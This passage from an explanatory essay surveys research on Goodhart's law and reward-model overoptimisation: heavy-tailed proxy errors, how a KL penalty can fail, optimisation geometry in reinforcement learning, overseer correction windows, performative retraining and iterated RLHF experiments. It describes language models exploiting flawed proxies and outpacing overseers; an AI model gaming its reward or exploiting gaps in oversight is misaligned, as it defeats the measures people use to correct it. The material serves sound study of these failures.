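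A modest search may also fail to reveal a heavy tail. Gui and colleagues simulated errors from the Student-t family, whose tails follow power laws of varying heaviness. The four heaviest-tailed versions produced a clear decline within 512 draws at every correlation they tried. The lightest was still producing steady gains at 512, although in theory its results must eventually return to the average. Someone who stops at 512 draws would therefore be right to treat that proxy as safe, but the same judgment might be wrong for someone who takes a thousand times as many.

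When El-Mhamdi and Hoang combined a bounded goal with log-normal errors, whose logarithms follow a bell curve, the goal score in their numerical calculations rose, fell, and then rose again to a higher level than before. They could not prove that this pattern was real, and they warned that the calculations might be unreliable. Log-normal errors are heavy-tailed, so by the later theorems the goal score must eventually return to its average, even if the second rise is real.

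### Why a distance penalty may not help

When developers train a language model on human feedback, they usually reduce the reward by a penalty based on the KL divergence between the model and its starting version, which limits how far its behaviour can drift. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this safeguard can fail completely when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. In that case, some models achieve arbitrarily high average proxy scores while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model.

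When proxy scores have a heavy tail, a model can raise its average score while barely changing its behaviour, by very rarely giving an answer with an extremely high score. Suppose that the chance of a proxy score above t is 1/t³ for the original model. A model that gives answers scoring above 1,000 in 1% of cases, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average by more than 10 points with a KL divergence from the original of about 0.15 nats. A model that gives answers scoring above 1,000,000 in one case out of 100,000 also gains more than 10 points, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If proxy scores followed a standard normal distribution instead, raising the average by 10 points would take at least 50 nats. Because both models behave as before in almost all cases, their average goal score hardly changes, provided that the goal score has a light tail.

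The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues say that the result depends on the course of training, and they consider it more likely that reward and distance both grow. Reassuringly, they also prove that if goal and error are independent and light-tailed, and the goal has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty raises the expected goal score without limit.

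To see which case applies in practice, they examined two reward models, which learn to predict human ratings and then serve as the proxy in training. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also scored 16,000 texts written by a language model with the larger one. The scores looked approximately bell-shaped in most of these tests, though one was ambiguous. They then ran an automated search for high-scoring text. If a language model used the best result in 1% of its answers, it would move more than 13 nats from its starting behaviour and gain only about 0.02 points of reward, whereas heavy tails would allow large gains with little change in behaviour. This is decent evidence of light tails in those two models, but it does not cover other reward models or text that a better search might have found.

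### Errors that depend on the goal

The light tails are hard to reconcile with experiments by Gao and colleagues, in which optimising against reward models eventually lowered the goal score. This should not happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent.

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which a simple dependence between the proxy's error and the goal is enough to make strong selection fail. Goal scores follow a standard bell curve. For options with goal scores between −1 and 1, the proxy has a bell-curve error with a standard deviation of 2, and for all others it is exactly right. The proxy is unbiased at every level of the goal, and none of its errors has a heavy tail. But an option's goal score exceeds 6 only about once in a billion draws, while a mediocre option, with a goal score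 between −1 and 1, is more than a million times as likely to reach a proxy score above 6 through a large error. Very strict selection therefore picks mediocre options almost every time. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the expected goal score goes to 0, but it should go to 1, because mediocre options with higher goal scores need smaller errors to reach a very high proxy score. With independent light-tailed errors, the expected goal score could instead grow without limit.

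The outcome is worse if the noisiest options are also the worst. Gui and colleagues show that when normally distributed errors have different spreads at different goal levels, an unlimited search ends up at the goal level with the widest spread. They simulated goal scores from about −1.73 to 1.73, with the most noise at the lowest scores. In the worst case, the goal score fell by 1.94 from its peak within 512 draws, to below the level of random selection. In one of the failing cases, the proxy's rank accuracy was 0.83, so the proxy might well have passed a conventional quality check.

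El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the proxy's errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal, but have slightly heavier tails where the goal is lower. If the goal has no lower limit, strict enough selection pushes the goal's expected score towards minus infinity.

They also simulated a more familiar case, a recommendation algorithm that changes its user's tastes. The designers' measure underestimates how quickly the user gets hooked on what the algorithm shows. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The candidate that did best on the measure scored 61,099 on it but only 986 on the goal, while the best available goal score was 56,539. The simulation is very simple, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not present it as strong evidence about real platforms. But it shows a plausible source of dependent errors, because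 the more an algorithm influences its users, the more a wrong assumption about that influence matters.

### Benign, weak and strong regimes

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the independence assumption and defined four regimes by how the goal changes as the proxy threshold rises.

| Regime | What happens to the goal | Conditions that produce it |
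|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | It reaches its maximum and the proxy stays informative | Heavy-tailed goal, light-tailed independent error |
| Benign | It reaches its maximum, although its correlation with the proxy fades among the top options | Goal and error follow a joint bell curve, and the goal varies more |
| Weak | It stays below some level short of its maximum | Light-tailed goal, heavy-tailed independent error |
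| Strong | It falls to its minimum | Heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest where the goal is lowest |

The two papers define "strong" and "weak" differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the effect strong when proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the top options, even if the goal score only returns to its average. Majka and El-Mhamdi call it strong only when the goal falls to its minimum. An independent power-law error combined with a bounded goal therefore counts as strong in the 2024 paper and weak in the 2025 one.

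Their benign result covers goals and errors that are correlated with each other, as long as both follow a joint bell curve and the goal varies more than the error. If the error varies more and tends to be high where the goal is low, a higher proxy score may predict a lower goal score from the start of selection. But even then, the expected goal score can't rise and then fall, because on a joint bell curve it is a straight-line function of the proxy score. A rise followed by a fall is evidence that the bell-curve assumption is wrong somewhere.

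In their example of the strong regime, huge errors come mainly from options with goal scores near the minimum of zero. A lighter error tail makes the outcome worse here. When the chance of an error above t falls as 1/t², doubling the proxy threshold cuts the expected goal score to a quarter, and when it falls as 1/t⁴, to a sixteenth. The rule that heavier tails are more dangerous was derived for errors that are independent of the goal, and it can reverse when errors depend on the goal.

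Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that the strong regime is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI. They say that the gap between what developers intend and what a model learns is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better outcome, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. They conclude that there should be a principled limit on how far developers optimise such systems.

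The second claim is well supported when the only evidence comes from weaker optimisation, because a short search can miss a flaw at the top of the ranking. The first claim is harder to accept. The strong regime also requires narrow conditions, since the errors have to be most extreme where the goal is lowest, and none of these theorems establishes how common that is. Gui and colleagues checked real pools of AI-generated answers and found that declines caused by the top of the ranking were rare and occurred only in code generation. That finding covers limited searches on tasks with checkable answers, so it doesn't refute Maier and colleagues, but it doesn't support the idea that collapse is normal either.

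### Agents that act over many steps

The models described so far all select among finished options. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied agents that take one action after another. They used Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states and collects rewards along the way. The agent's action in each state determines the probabilities of the next state. One reward function represents the goal and another the proxy.

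Any behaviour in such a world can be described by how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Each behaviour is then a point in a many-dimensional space, and the possible behaviours together fill a solid with flat faces and sharp corners. The total reward rises steadily in one fixed direction. Optimising the proxy means moving as far as possible in the direction in which the proxy reward rises, without leaving the solid.

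A walk across a room illustrates this in two dimensions. Suppose the proxy rises to the north and the goal rises in a direction 60 degrees east of north. Each metre the walker goes north adds one point of proxy and half a point of goal. Eventually the walker reaches a slanting wall, and the only way to get further north is to follow it in a direction 60 degrees west of north. Each metre along the wall still adds half a point of proxy, but it lowers the goal score by half a point. The goal score starts to fall because the wall blocks every move that would raise both scores, even though the directions in which the proxy and the goal rise have not changed.

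This explains why proxy failures tend to come late. After each new wall, the path of steepest ascent gains less proxy per unit of distance, so its direction is further from the proxy's own and more likely to lower the goal. Some flawed proxies do no harm because, if the proxy and goal directions are close enough, the same corner may be best for both.

Karwowski and colleagues used a pressure parameter, λ = e^(−α), to measure how hard the agent optimises, where α sets how random its behaviour is. Near λ = 0 the agent acts at random, and near λ = 1 it always takes the action with the highest expected proxy reward. A program solves the problem almost exactly at every pressure, so λ describes how strictly the agent follows the proxy once the search is over, not its speed or search effort.

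"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" reports 30,400 tests in small artificial worlds, including grids, a cliff edge, trees and random networks of states. Each test used two randomly drawn reward functions, one as the goal and a blend of the two as the proxy, with the proportions varied across tests. In 19.3% of the tests, the goal score rose and then fell as optimisation pressure increased. This figure includes drops of any size and depends on how the worlds and rewards were chosen, so it is not an estimate of the failure rate of real systems. It is still a useful check on intuition, because most of the flawed proxies did not produce this rise and fall.

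The geometry also suggests a stopping rule. If the designer knows an upper limit on the angle between proxy and goal, the agent can stop when its proxy gain per unit of distance drops below a threshold set by the sine of that angle. In the room, with a limit of 60 degrees, the threshold is 0.87 points per metre. The walker earns 1 point per metre going north and may continue, but would earn only 0.5 along the wall, so the walker stops at the wall. This partly answers Maier and colleagues, because the designer can work out a safe stopping point in advance, provided that somebody can put a limit on how wrong the proxy is.

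In the tests the rule prevented every decline, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the kind of world, because it has to protect every goal within the permitted angle. If the goal had risen 60 degrees west of north, the path along the wall would have been the best part of the walk, and stopping would have missed it. If the designer sets the limit on the angle too low, the rule no longer guarantees that a decline will be prevented.

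### Does greater efficiency always make the goal worse?

In 2022 the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed a "strong version" of Goodhart's law, in which optimising a proxy too efficiently makes results on the real goal worse, often far worse than if people had done nothing. He thought this explained failures well outside computing, such as schools that teach to standardised tests at the expense of broader skills.

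He uses overfitting as his model. A developer wants a program that labels new images correctly, but can only train it on a fixed set of examples. Performance on those examples is the proxy. At first the program learns patterns that hold for all images, so it improves on both the training examples and new images. Once it has exhausted those patterns, it can improve on the training examples only by fitting their accidental details, and its performance on new images declines. The usual remedy is early stopping, guided by regular checks on a separate set of images. Unlike Karwowski and colleagues' rule, this requires no limit on the proxy's error, but it does need a second measure that stays closer to the goal.

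Sohl-Dickstein noted that the familiar explanation for disappointing winners, that the highest score probably includes a lucky error, accounts for a growing gap between proxy and goal but not for a goal that gets worse in absolute terms. The bell-curve example supports this: selecting the highest scorer from 1,000 draws instead of ten produces a larger gap but also a better option.

For the same reason, his law cannot be universal. When errors are independent and light-tailed, a more efficient optimiser achieves more of the goal at every level of effort. Overfitting belongs to a different class of problem, in which the last improvements on the proxy reduce performance on the goal, as they do along the wall of the room. He is right that efficiency does harm where that trade-off exists, but the trade-off depends on the particular proxy, and efficiency alone does not create it.

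Overfitting can get worse and then better as the optimiser becomes more capable. Sohl-Dickstein fitted three models to the same ten data points. The model with 4 adjustable parameters followed the points smoothly but missed some of them. The model with 10 had just enough parameters to pass through every point, but it swung wildly between them. The model with 10,000 passed through every point and stayed smooth. The parameters determine which curves a model can produce, so they are a form of reach. Here a moderate increase in reach caused the wild swings, and a huge increase removed them. Sohl-Dickstein called it a terrible idea to apply this remedy to institutions by blindly making them better at pursuing the wrong goals.

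*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within its own model, that a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. The smooth curve with 10,000 parameters is not a counterexample, because a model that only fits ten points cannot act on the world. The paper also proves "Goldilocks' law", which states that however little information about the goal the designers can supply, some proxy will let an agent improve on the present state of affairs, provided that they limit its capabilities tightly enough. The theorem guarantees that such a proxy and limit exist, but the designers would still have to find them.

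## Mathematical models of speed: who adapts faster, the optimiser or the overseer

None of the models above includes time, so speed matters in them only if it leads to more tries. Whether it does depends on what ends the search, as with Bob's plans for Alice's journey. A faster optimiser gets more tries if the search runs until a person steps in and that person works no faster than before.

The hit-probability formula for a rare exploit needs only one change to cover this. The number of tries becomes the rate r, in tries per hour, multiplied by the correction window W, in hours:

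chance of a hit = 1 − (1 − p)^(r × W).

Suppose each try has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the exploit, and the optimiser makes 100 tries an hour for 10 hours.

| Case | Tries per hour | Hours until correction | Total tries | Chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 9.5% |
| Optimiser ten times faster | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 63% |
| Optimiser and overseer both ten times faster | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 9.5% |
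| Optimiser ten times faster, tries capped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 9.5% |
| Optimiser ten times faster, exploit out of reach | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0% |

Only the product of rate and window matters, so making the optimiser ten times faster has the same effect as making the overseer ten times slower.

Speeding up the overseer is often the harder part. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned that slow human reactions could cancel out our control over machines, even machines no more intelligent than we are. He compared this to a driver who sees a wall but reacts only after the car has hit it. An overseer with the power to stop a machine also needs to know when to use it. If a machine handles its data faster than people can follow, Wiener wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

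The correction window therefore includes the time to notice a problem, understand it and fix it. Suppose eight of the ten hours go to waiting for a manager's approval and two to engineering. Engineers who work ten times faster shorten the window only to 8.2 hours, which lowers the chance of a hit against the faster optimiser from 63% to 56%.

The formula also assumes that every try has the same chance of success. Wiener described draughts programs that learned from their own games and could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. Extra speed helps an optimiser that learns like this more than the formula implies, because its tries improve over time. It helps less than the formula implies if the optimiser mostly repeats earlier tries.

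### Discovery and damage

Speed can do harm by letting the optimiser find an exploit, and use it more often, before anyone corrects the proxy.

Suppose the optimiser in the table uses the exploit on every try after finding it. The expected number of uses in the ten-hour correction window is about 48 at 100 tries an hour and about 3,680, or 76 times as many, at 1,000 tries an hour. The faster optimiser tends to find the exploit earlier and then uses it more often. When the optimiser is unlikely to find the exploit within the window, the expected number of uses is roughly p × (r × W)²/2, so doubling the speed roughly quadruples the damage, and halving the window cuts it to about a quarter.

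Wiener describes a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum output. Unsold bottles bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory does this damage without searching for or discovering anything. If it ran ten times as fast, the same pile of bottles would build up in about 18 days.

The damage also depends on what triggers the correction. If a person steps in one hour after an exploit is first used, a tenfold increase in speed means ten times as many uses. If an automatic alarm stops the process after 50 uses, the damage is the same at either speed, because the alarm responds to the number of uses rather than the time elapsed. The five-second trading pause during the market crash of 2010 was also automatic. An alarm that counts uses can only count those of exploits its designers programmed it to detect.

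If a single use of the exploit does irreversible harm, the overseer has to act before the first use, and later uses hardly matter. The relevant figure in the table is then the chance of at least one use, which is 9.5% for the slower optimiser and 63% for the faster one. Regular inspections don't help unless they remove the exploit. If an overseer inspects the slower optimiser every ten hours and misses the exploit each time, the chance of irreversible harm over 100 hours is 63%.

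Irreversible harm also prevents learning from mistakes. Wiener thought learning machines might one day control the weapons in a push-button war. Nobody could train them on real wars, because enough wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity first. Designers would have to use war games instead, and if the scoring rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points but sacrifice the country's survival.

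A proxy can also do gradual harm without any rare exploit. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a machine that improves some of the things a person cares about by taking resources from the others. In its example, the value of a recommendation system is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four scores can add up to at most 100, and the proxy includes only revenue and engagement.

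Suppose that diversity and well-being start at 7.07 each and revenue and engagement start at zero, for a total of 14.1. As the machine shifts resources to revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four stand at 5, then falls back to 14.1 as diversity and well-being drop to zero. If the machine takes ten weeks to reach the best point, a designer who revises the proxy after ten weeks gets the full benefit. If the machine moves twice as fast, the total will already be back at 14.1 by then.

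Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under certain conditions, a machine that optimises any fixed, incomplete proxy for long enough leaves the person it serves worse off than at the start. They also showed that, even under adversarial assumptions, the person can benefit by changing the proxy at regular intervals to suit the current allocation of resources. This suggests that a sensible interval depends on how much the machine changes the allocation between revisions, so a faster machine needs more frequent revisions.

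### Who leads when both sides adapt

In the models so far, the optimiser ignores the overseer. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar et al., 2021) studies how each side adapts to the other. A decision-maker, such as a bank or an email provider, uses a statistical model to classify people or messages. Agents, such as loan applicants or spammers, change their visible features to get a better result. For example, a loan applicant might open several credit cards to raise a credit score without becoming any more likely to repay.

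Most earlier work treated the interaction between decision-maker and agents as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower then gives its best reply. The decision-maker was always the leader, and the agents replied at once. Zrnic and colleagues instead assumed that agents adapt at a fixed pace, so the decision-maker can be proactive, updating more slowly than the agents, or reactive, updating faster.

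Their main theorem is that the slower side leads, meaning that it commits to a choice and the faster side responds. If an email provider leaves a spam filter in place for months, spammers do best to write whatever gets past it. The provider should therefore choose the filter that will work best once the spammers have adapted. If the provider instead retrains the filter every couple of hours, while the spammers rewrite their messages once a week, the spammers lead. A message that beats the current filter may be useless by the evening, so they have to consider how the retrained filter will treat it.

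People can exploit a system's quick reactions. Zrnic and colleagues cite research by Möhlmann and Zalmanson on ride-share drivers who agreed to log off together, then logged back on once fares had risen. The tactic worked because the pricing algorithm quickly raised fares in response to the apparent shortage of drivers.

Still, everyone can be better off if the agents lead. One of the paper's two main examples is linear regression, where the decision-maker predicts an outcome by multiplying features by weights. In a simple case, there is one standardised feature whose correct weight is 1, and each agent can raise it by up to 2 units. An agent's gain is the increase multiplied by the weight.

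If the agents lead, they raise the feature by only 1 unit. The decision-maker responds by lowering the weight to 0.5, which gives the agents a gain of 0.5. If they used the full 2 units, the weight would drop to 0.2 and their gain to 0.4. If the decision-maker leads, the agents cannot influence the weight, so they use the full 2 units. The decision-maker expects this and sets the weight at 0.2 from the start. The agents gain 0.4, and the decision-maker's loss, apart from unavoidable noise, is 0.4, compared with 0.25 when the agents lead. If the agents can raise the feature by at most 1 unit, the order makes no difference.

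This example depends on the decision-maker's formula having no constant term. With a constant term, the formula could cancel a uniform increase completely by subtracting the same amount from everyone's prediction.

This objection applies less to the other example, logistic regression. The decision-maker estimates the probability that each case is positive. Only agents whose true label is negative can change their features, by a limited amount, and their true labels stay the same. Zrnic and colleagues proved that both sides do at least as well when the agents lead, and that in some settings both do strictly better.

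They also ran simulations with 100 data points and 50,000 rounds, in which the faster side made 200 updates per round. When agents could change their features by up to 2 units and 10% or 50% of cases were truly positive, both sides did better with the agents leading. This advantage eventually disappeared if 90% of cases were positive, or if agents could change their features by only 1 unit. Replacing the limit with a penalty for changing features gave broadly similar results.

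In these two examples, agents who speed up until they outpace the decision-maker can leave both sides worse off. The theorems compare only the extremes, where one side is so much faster that it has practically settled on its best reply before the other moves again. They don't cover two sides adapting at similar speeds.

The results also assume that each side has exactly one best reply and that each version of the game has exactly one equilibrium. The agents must be "no-regret" learners, meaning that their long-run average result is about as good as if they had made the best single choice throughout. The decision-maker must know how fast the agents adapt, and the agents must not change their pace on purpose. Zrnic and colleagues note that if both sides could choose their pace and both wanted to lead, each might keep slowing down until they stopped interacting.

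The paper also does not show that fast correction stops gaming. The agents in the linear example still raise their feature by 1 unit when they lead. They choose from a fixed set of changes, so the model does not cover agents who use the time between updates to invent new exploits. The paper proves the shared benefit for only two kinds of model, so an overseer cannot assume that reacting faster will help elsewhere.

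### Retraining that does not settle down

Frequent correction can be unstable if each correction changes the behaviour the next one must deal with. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction "performative" when it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank then retrains its model on data that the old model helped to create.

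Perdomo and colleagues asked when this cycle reaches a stable point, where the model is the best one for the data that it produces itself. Their answer depends on the population's sensitivity ε, which limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the model. Retraining is sure to converge if

ε < γ/β.

Here the loss measures prediction error, γ is its minimum curvature, and β limits how quickly its slope can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of its original value. If it is 1 or more, retraining can fail to converge.

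In one of their examples, a model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the population responds so that the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. A model trained on outcomes of 1 predicts 1, so the next outcome is 0, and the retrained model predicts 0. The predictions keep alternating between 1 and 0, with a squared error of 1 each time, whereas a fixed prediction of one half would have a squared error of only 0.25. Retraining more often doesn't reduce the error and only makes the predictions switch more often.

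In the theory, progress depends on the number of retraining rounds, so an overseer who retrains daily instead of weekly reaches a stable point in a seventh of the time, if it can reach one at all. In an unstable system, daily retraining makes errors grow seven times as fast. For example, if each correction overshoots and leaves an error 1.2 times as large in the opposite direction, the error grows to about six times its original size after ten rounds, which take ten weeks with weekly retraining and ten days with daily retraining.

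Smaller corrections can help with overshooting. If the overseer moves only halfway to the newly fitted model each time, the error in this example shrinks to a tenth of its previous size each round. But if the population reinforces each error, so that full retraining makes it 1.2 times as large in the same direction, half-steps still increase it by 10% per round.

Perdomo and colleagues tested full retraining and small steps in a simulation of credit scoring. They used data on 18,357 people and let the simulated applicants alter three of the ten features, such as their number of open credit lines. Both methods converged when the applicants responded weakly to the model and diverged when they responded strongly. The small steps converged more slowly, but they converged even in cases that did not meet the theoretical condition for that method, so the condition is stricter than necessary.

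These models assume that the population fully adapts before each retraining, which makes the overseer what Zrnic and colleagues call a proactive decision-maker. They therefore do not cover the case where an overseer retrains before anyone has had time to react.

A stable model isn't necessarily a good one. A bank's model might be stable because its interest rates cause the defaults it predicts. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable models are close to the most accurate ones when the population's sensitivity is low and the loss meets certain conditions. But accuracy may be only a proxy for what the bank or its customers want.

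*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that any no-regret learning method leads to a weaker kind of stability, even when sensitivity is not low. The individual models may keep changing, but a random choice among all the models used so far becomes approximately stable. In the example of the contrary population, gradient descent with shrinking steps would stay close to one half instead of jumping between 0 and 1.

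This method can require deploying a great many versions of the model. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) aims to reduce that number. Until such methods work in practice, an overseer who makes small, cautious corrections has to make them often.

### Repairing a reward model in rounds

Developers of language models use a similar cycle called iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In each round they collect ratings of the model's latest answers, train a reward model on those ratings, and optimise the language model against it. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested whether repeatedly repairing the proxy prevents overoptimisation.

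Wolf and colleagues trained a language model with 410 million parameters for four rounds of 6,000 steps each. The reward models had 70 million or 160 million parameters. Another reward model, with 7 billion parameters, replaced the human raters and supplied the goal score. They varied how each round used the ratings from earlier rounds, how it combined the reward models, and which version of the language model it started from.

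The proxy gap narrowed from round to round, though most methods improved little after the third. In the first round, the goal score fell below zero once the language model had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting behaviour. By the fourth round, every way of combining the ratings kept the goal score above zero even at large distances. Some overoptimisation remained with every method.

Training each reward model on all the ratings collected so far worked best, probably partly because it provided more data. But reward models trained only on the newest ratings also did much better than the first one without having more data, so fresh ratings of the model's current behaviour are evidently useful in themselves.

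Improving the reward model did not always fix a language model that had already overoptimised. The most reliable approach was to restart each round from the original language model and train it with the improved reward model. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest version, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average goal score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Long optimisation had reduced the variety of its answers, so later training had a narrower range of answers to learn from. Starting from a blend of earlier versions led to steady improvement on average, but the runs that had overoptimised most severely did not recover.

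This is a mild form of irreversible harm. Correcting the reward model later may not undo it, but restoring the original is easy if the developer has kept a copy. If the system has already acted in the world, restoring that copy would not undo what it did.

The experiment does not test the speed of correction, because every round had the same number of steps. A direct test would keep the total number of steps and ratings the same and vary how often the developer updated the reward model.

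Wolf and colleagues also raised the possibility that iterated training only leads to new forms of overoptimisation. Their results are encouraging about the amount of overoptimisation, since the gap narrowed, but they measured scores and did not examine whether the remaining exploits were harder to notice.

Suppose that nine tries in 100,000 find an obvious exploit and one in 100,000 finds a subtle one. An overseer who quickly removes every obvious exploit leaves only the subtle ones, which cuts the chance that a try finds an exploit by 90%. An optimiser ten times as fast is then as likely to find a subtle exploit as the slower optimiser was to find any exploit before the repair. Because nobody notices a subtle exploit, its correction window is also longer, and the damage can build up for longer.

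Removing the obvious exploits still helps the overseer. Quick repairs do more harm than good only if they make the optimiser more likely to find subtle exploits, for example because training keeps rewarding whatever the overseer has missed, or if the overseer checks less often because it sees fewer failures.

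## Experiments that vary search effort and hold the system fixed

Wolf and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human raters, so they could measure the goal throughout training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced this design and remains the reference point for experiments on search effort.

Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to compare 100,000 pairs of answers to everyday instructions. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons, and used each one as the proxy objective for a language model with 1.2 billion parameters. The gold model scored the results, but the optimiser had no access to those scores.

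They varied search effort in two ways. In best-of-n, they drew up to 60,000 answers per question. In reinforcement learning, they trained for more steps, each of which makes the language model more likely to give answers with high proxy scores. With both methods, the average gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

### How quickly the goal declines

Simple formulas described the gold score well. They use a distance d, which is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original:

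best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how much the goal gains from early optimisation, and β how quickly further optimisation erodes that gain. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the goal reached a higher peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, then tested its predictions on searches of up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less secure because it gives an infinite slope at the start of training, which cannot be right.

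The two formulas differ greatly in how much further search it takes to lose the whole gain after the peak. Under best-of-n, the gold score returns to its starting level at twice the distance of its peak, which is four times the KL. If the peak comes at 3 nats, or about 54 draws, the gain disappears at 12 nats, or about 440,000 draws. Under reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the peak distance. KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so distance grew roughly in proportion to steps. If the gold score peaked at step 1,000, it would therefore return to its starting level by about step 2,700.

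Searching three times too long would lose about 3% of the peak gain in this best-of-n example, but more than the entire gain in reinforcement learning. A training step involves many answers, so it isn't equivalent to one draw, and 440,000 draws is well beyond what anyone tested. Still, searching for longer clearly carries a different risk when each sample is drawn afresh than when each step builds on the previous one.

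The second formula also predicts how much it helps to repair the proxy along the way. If a developer splits the distance d into k equal stages and trains a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by βd log k. Gao and colleagues derived this by assuming that α and β stay the same in every stage, and they did not test it. If the prediction holds, the benefit depends on how far the model moves between repairs.

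### The same proxy score by two routes

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to achieve the same improvement and before it overoptimised. It therefore looks safer than best-of-n at a given KL divergence.

Most of that apparent safety comes from measuring with KL, which also counts changes that affect neither score. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at equal proxy scores, their gold scores were much closer. Reinforcement learning, which moved the model further, had a larger proxy gap at first but later reached a higher peak gold score.

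### Larger language models

Gao and colleagues briefly compared two language models of different sizes, keeping the proxy the same. The 6-billion-parameter model started with better answers than the 1.2-billion-parameter model and gained less from optimisation. The researchers had thought the larger model might overoptimise much sooner, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and its proxy gap was almost the same.

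This is mild evidence against the idea that a more capable system automatically makes a given proxy fail more badly. But it rests on only two model sizes, and Gao and colleagues did not consider either model powerful enough to manipulate its reward model deliberately. They warned that their curves might not hold for systems that could.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found a stronger effect of model size. They studied direct preference optimisation (DPO) and two related methods, in which a language model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better, without a separate reward model. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven strengths of KL penalty. As a stand-in for the goal, they used how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to one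 from the dataset.

Quality again rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point. Models with a weak penalty typically did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The decline began before they had seen any example twice, so repeated data did not cause it.

The smallest model overoptimised the most, almost from the start. The largest was more robust, and with one of the three methods it declined little or not at all. These results seem to conflict with the earlier one, but a better proxy may explain most of the difference. In these methods a single network is both the optimiser and, implicitly, the proxy, so a larger network improves both. Larger reward models also held up better in the experiments by Gao and colleagues.

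Rafailov and colleagues also found that weaker models relied more on simple features such as answer length. Correcting for length changed the curves but did not stop the decline. The reinforcement learning formula and a plain quadratic in d fitted their results about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than any exact equation for it.

### How much search a proxy can bear

A developer has to decide how far to optimise before seeing the decline. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how the answer depends on the amount of data behind the proxy. They analysed a simple model in which the gold scores of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. If the proxy comes from M comparisons and the optimiser may move K nats, the average gain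 cannot exceed

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit on the gain depends on whichever is smaller, the distance allowed or the term for the data. Suppose p is 1%. With 600 comparisons, moving further than about 2.6 nats cannot raise the limit, and best-of-n reaches that distance at about 34 draws. With 300,000 comparisons, the distance is 8.7 nats, which best-of-n reaches at roughly 16,000 draws. In this example, the useful number of draws therefore grows almost in proportion to the number of comparisons, although the limit on the gain less than doubles.

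The formula sets an upper limit but does not imply that the goal declines once the optimiser goes past the useful distance. A proxy with harmless errors might stop helping without making things worse.

To test the predicted effect of data, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They drew up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score for each proxy. These peaks grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), as predicted, while M and √M fitted much worse. For the smallest proxy, however, plain log M explained 99.0% of the variation and √(log M) explained 99.2%, and log M fitted slightly better when the comparisons contained random errors. The experiment supports very slow growth but doesn't establish its exact form.

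Aouad and colleagues used gold scores to find each peak, but a developer working with real users would not have so many of them. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the point at which overoptimisation begins, which they call the hacking threshold. It has the same difficulty because it needs a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores.

Their work also separates the amount of search from how strictly the final choice follows the proxy. In soft best-of-n, the system draws n answers and, instead of always taking the top one, picks each with a probability proportional to exp(λ × proxy score). A larger λ makes the choice follow the proxy more strictly.

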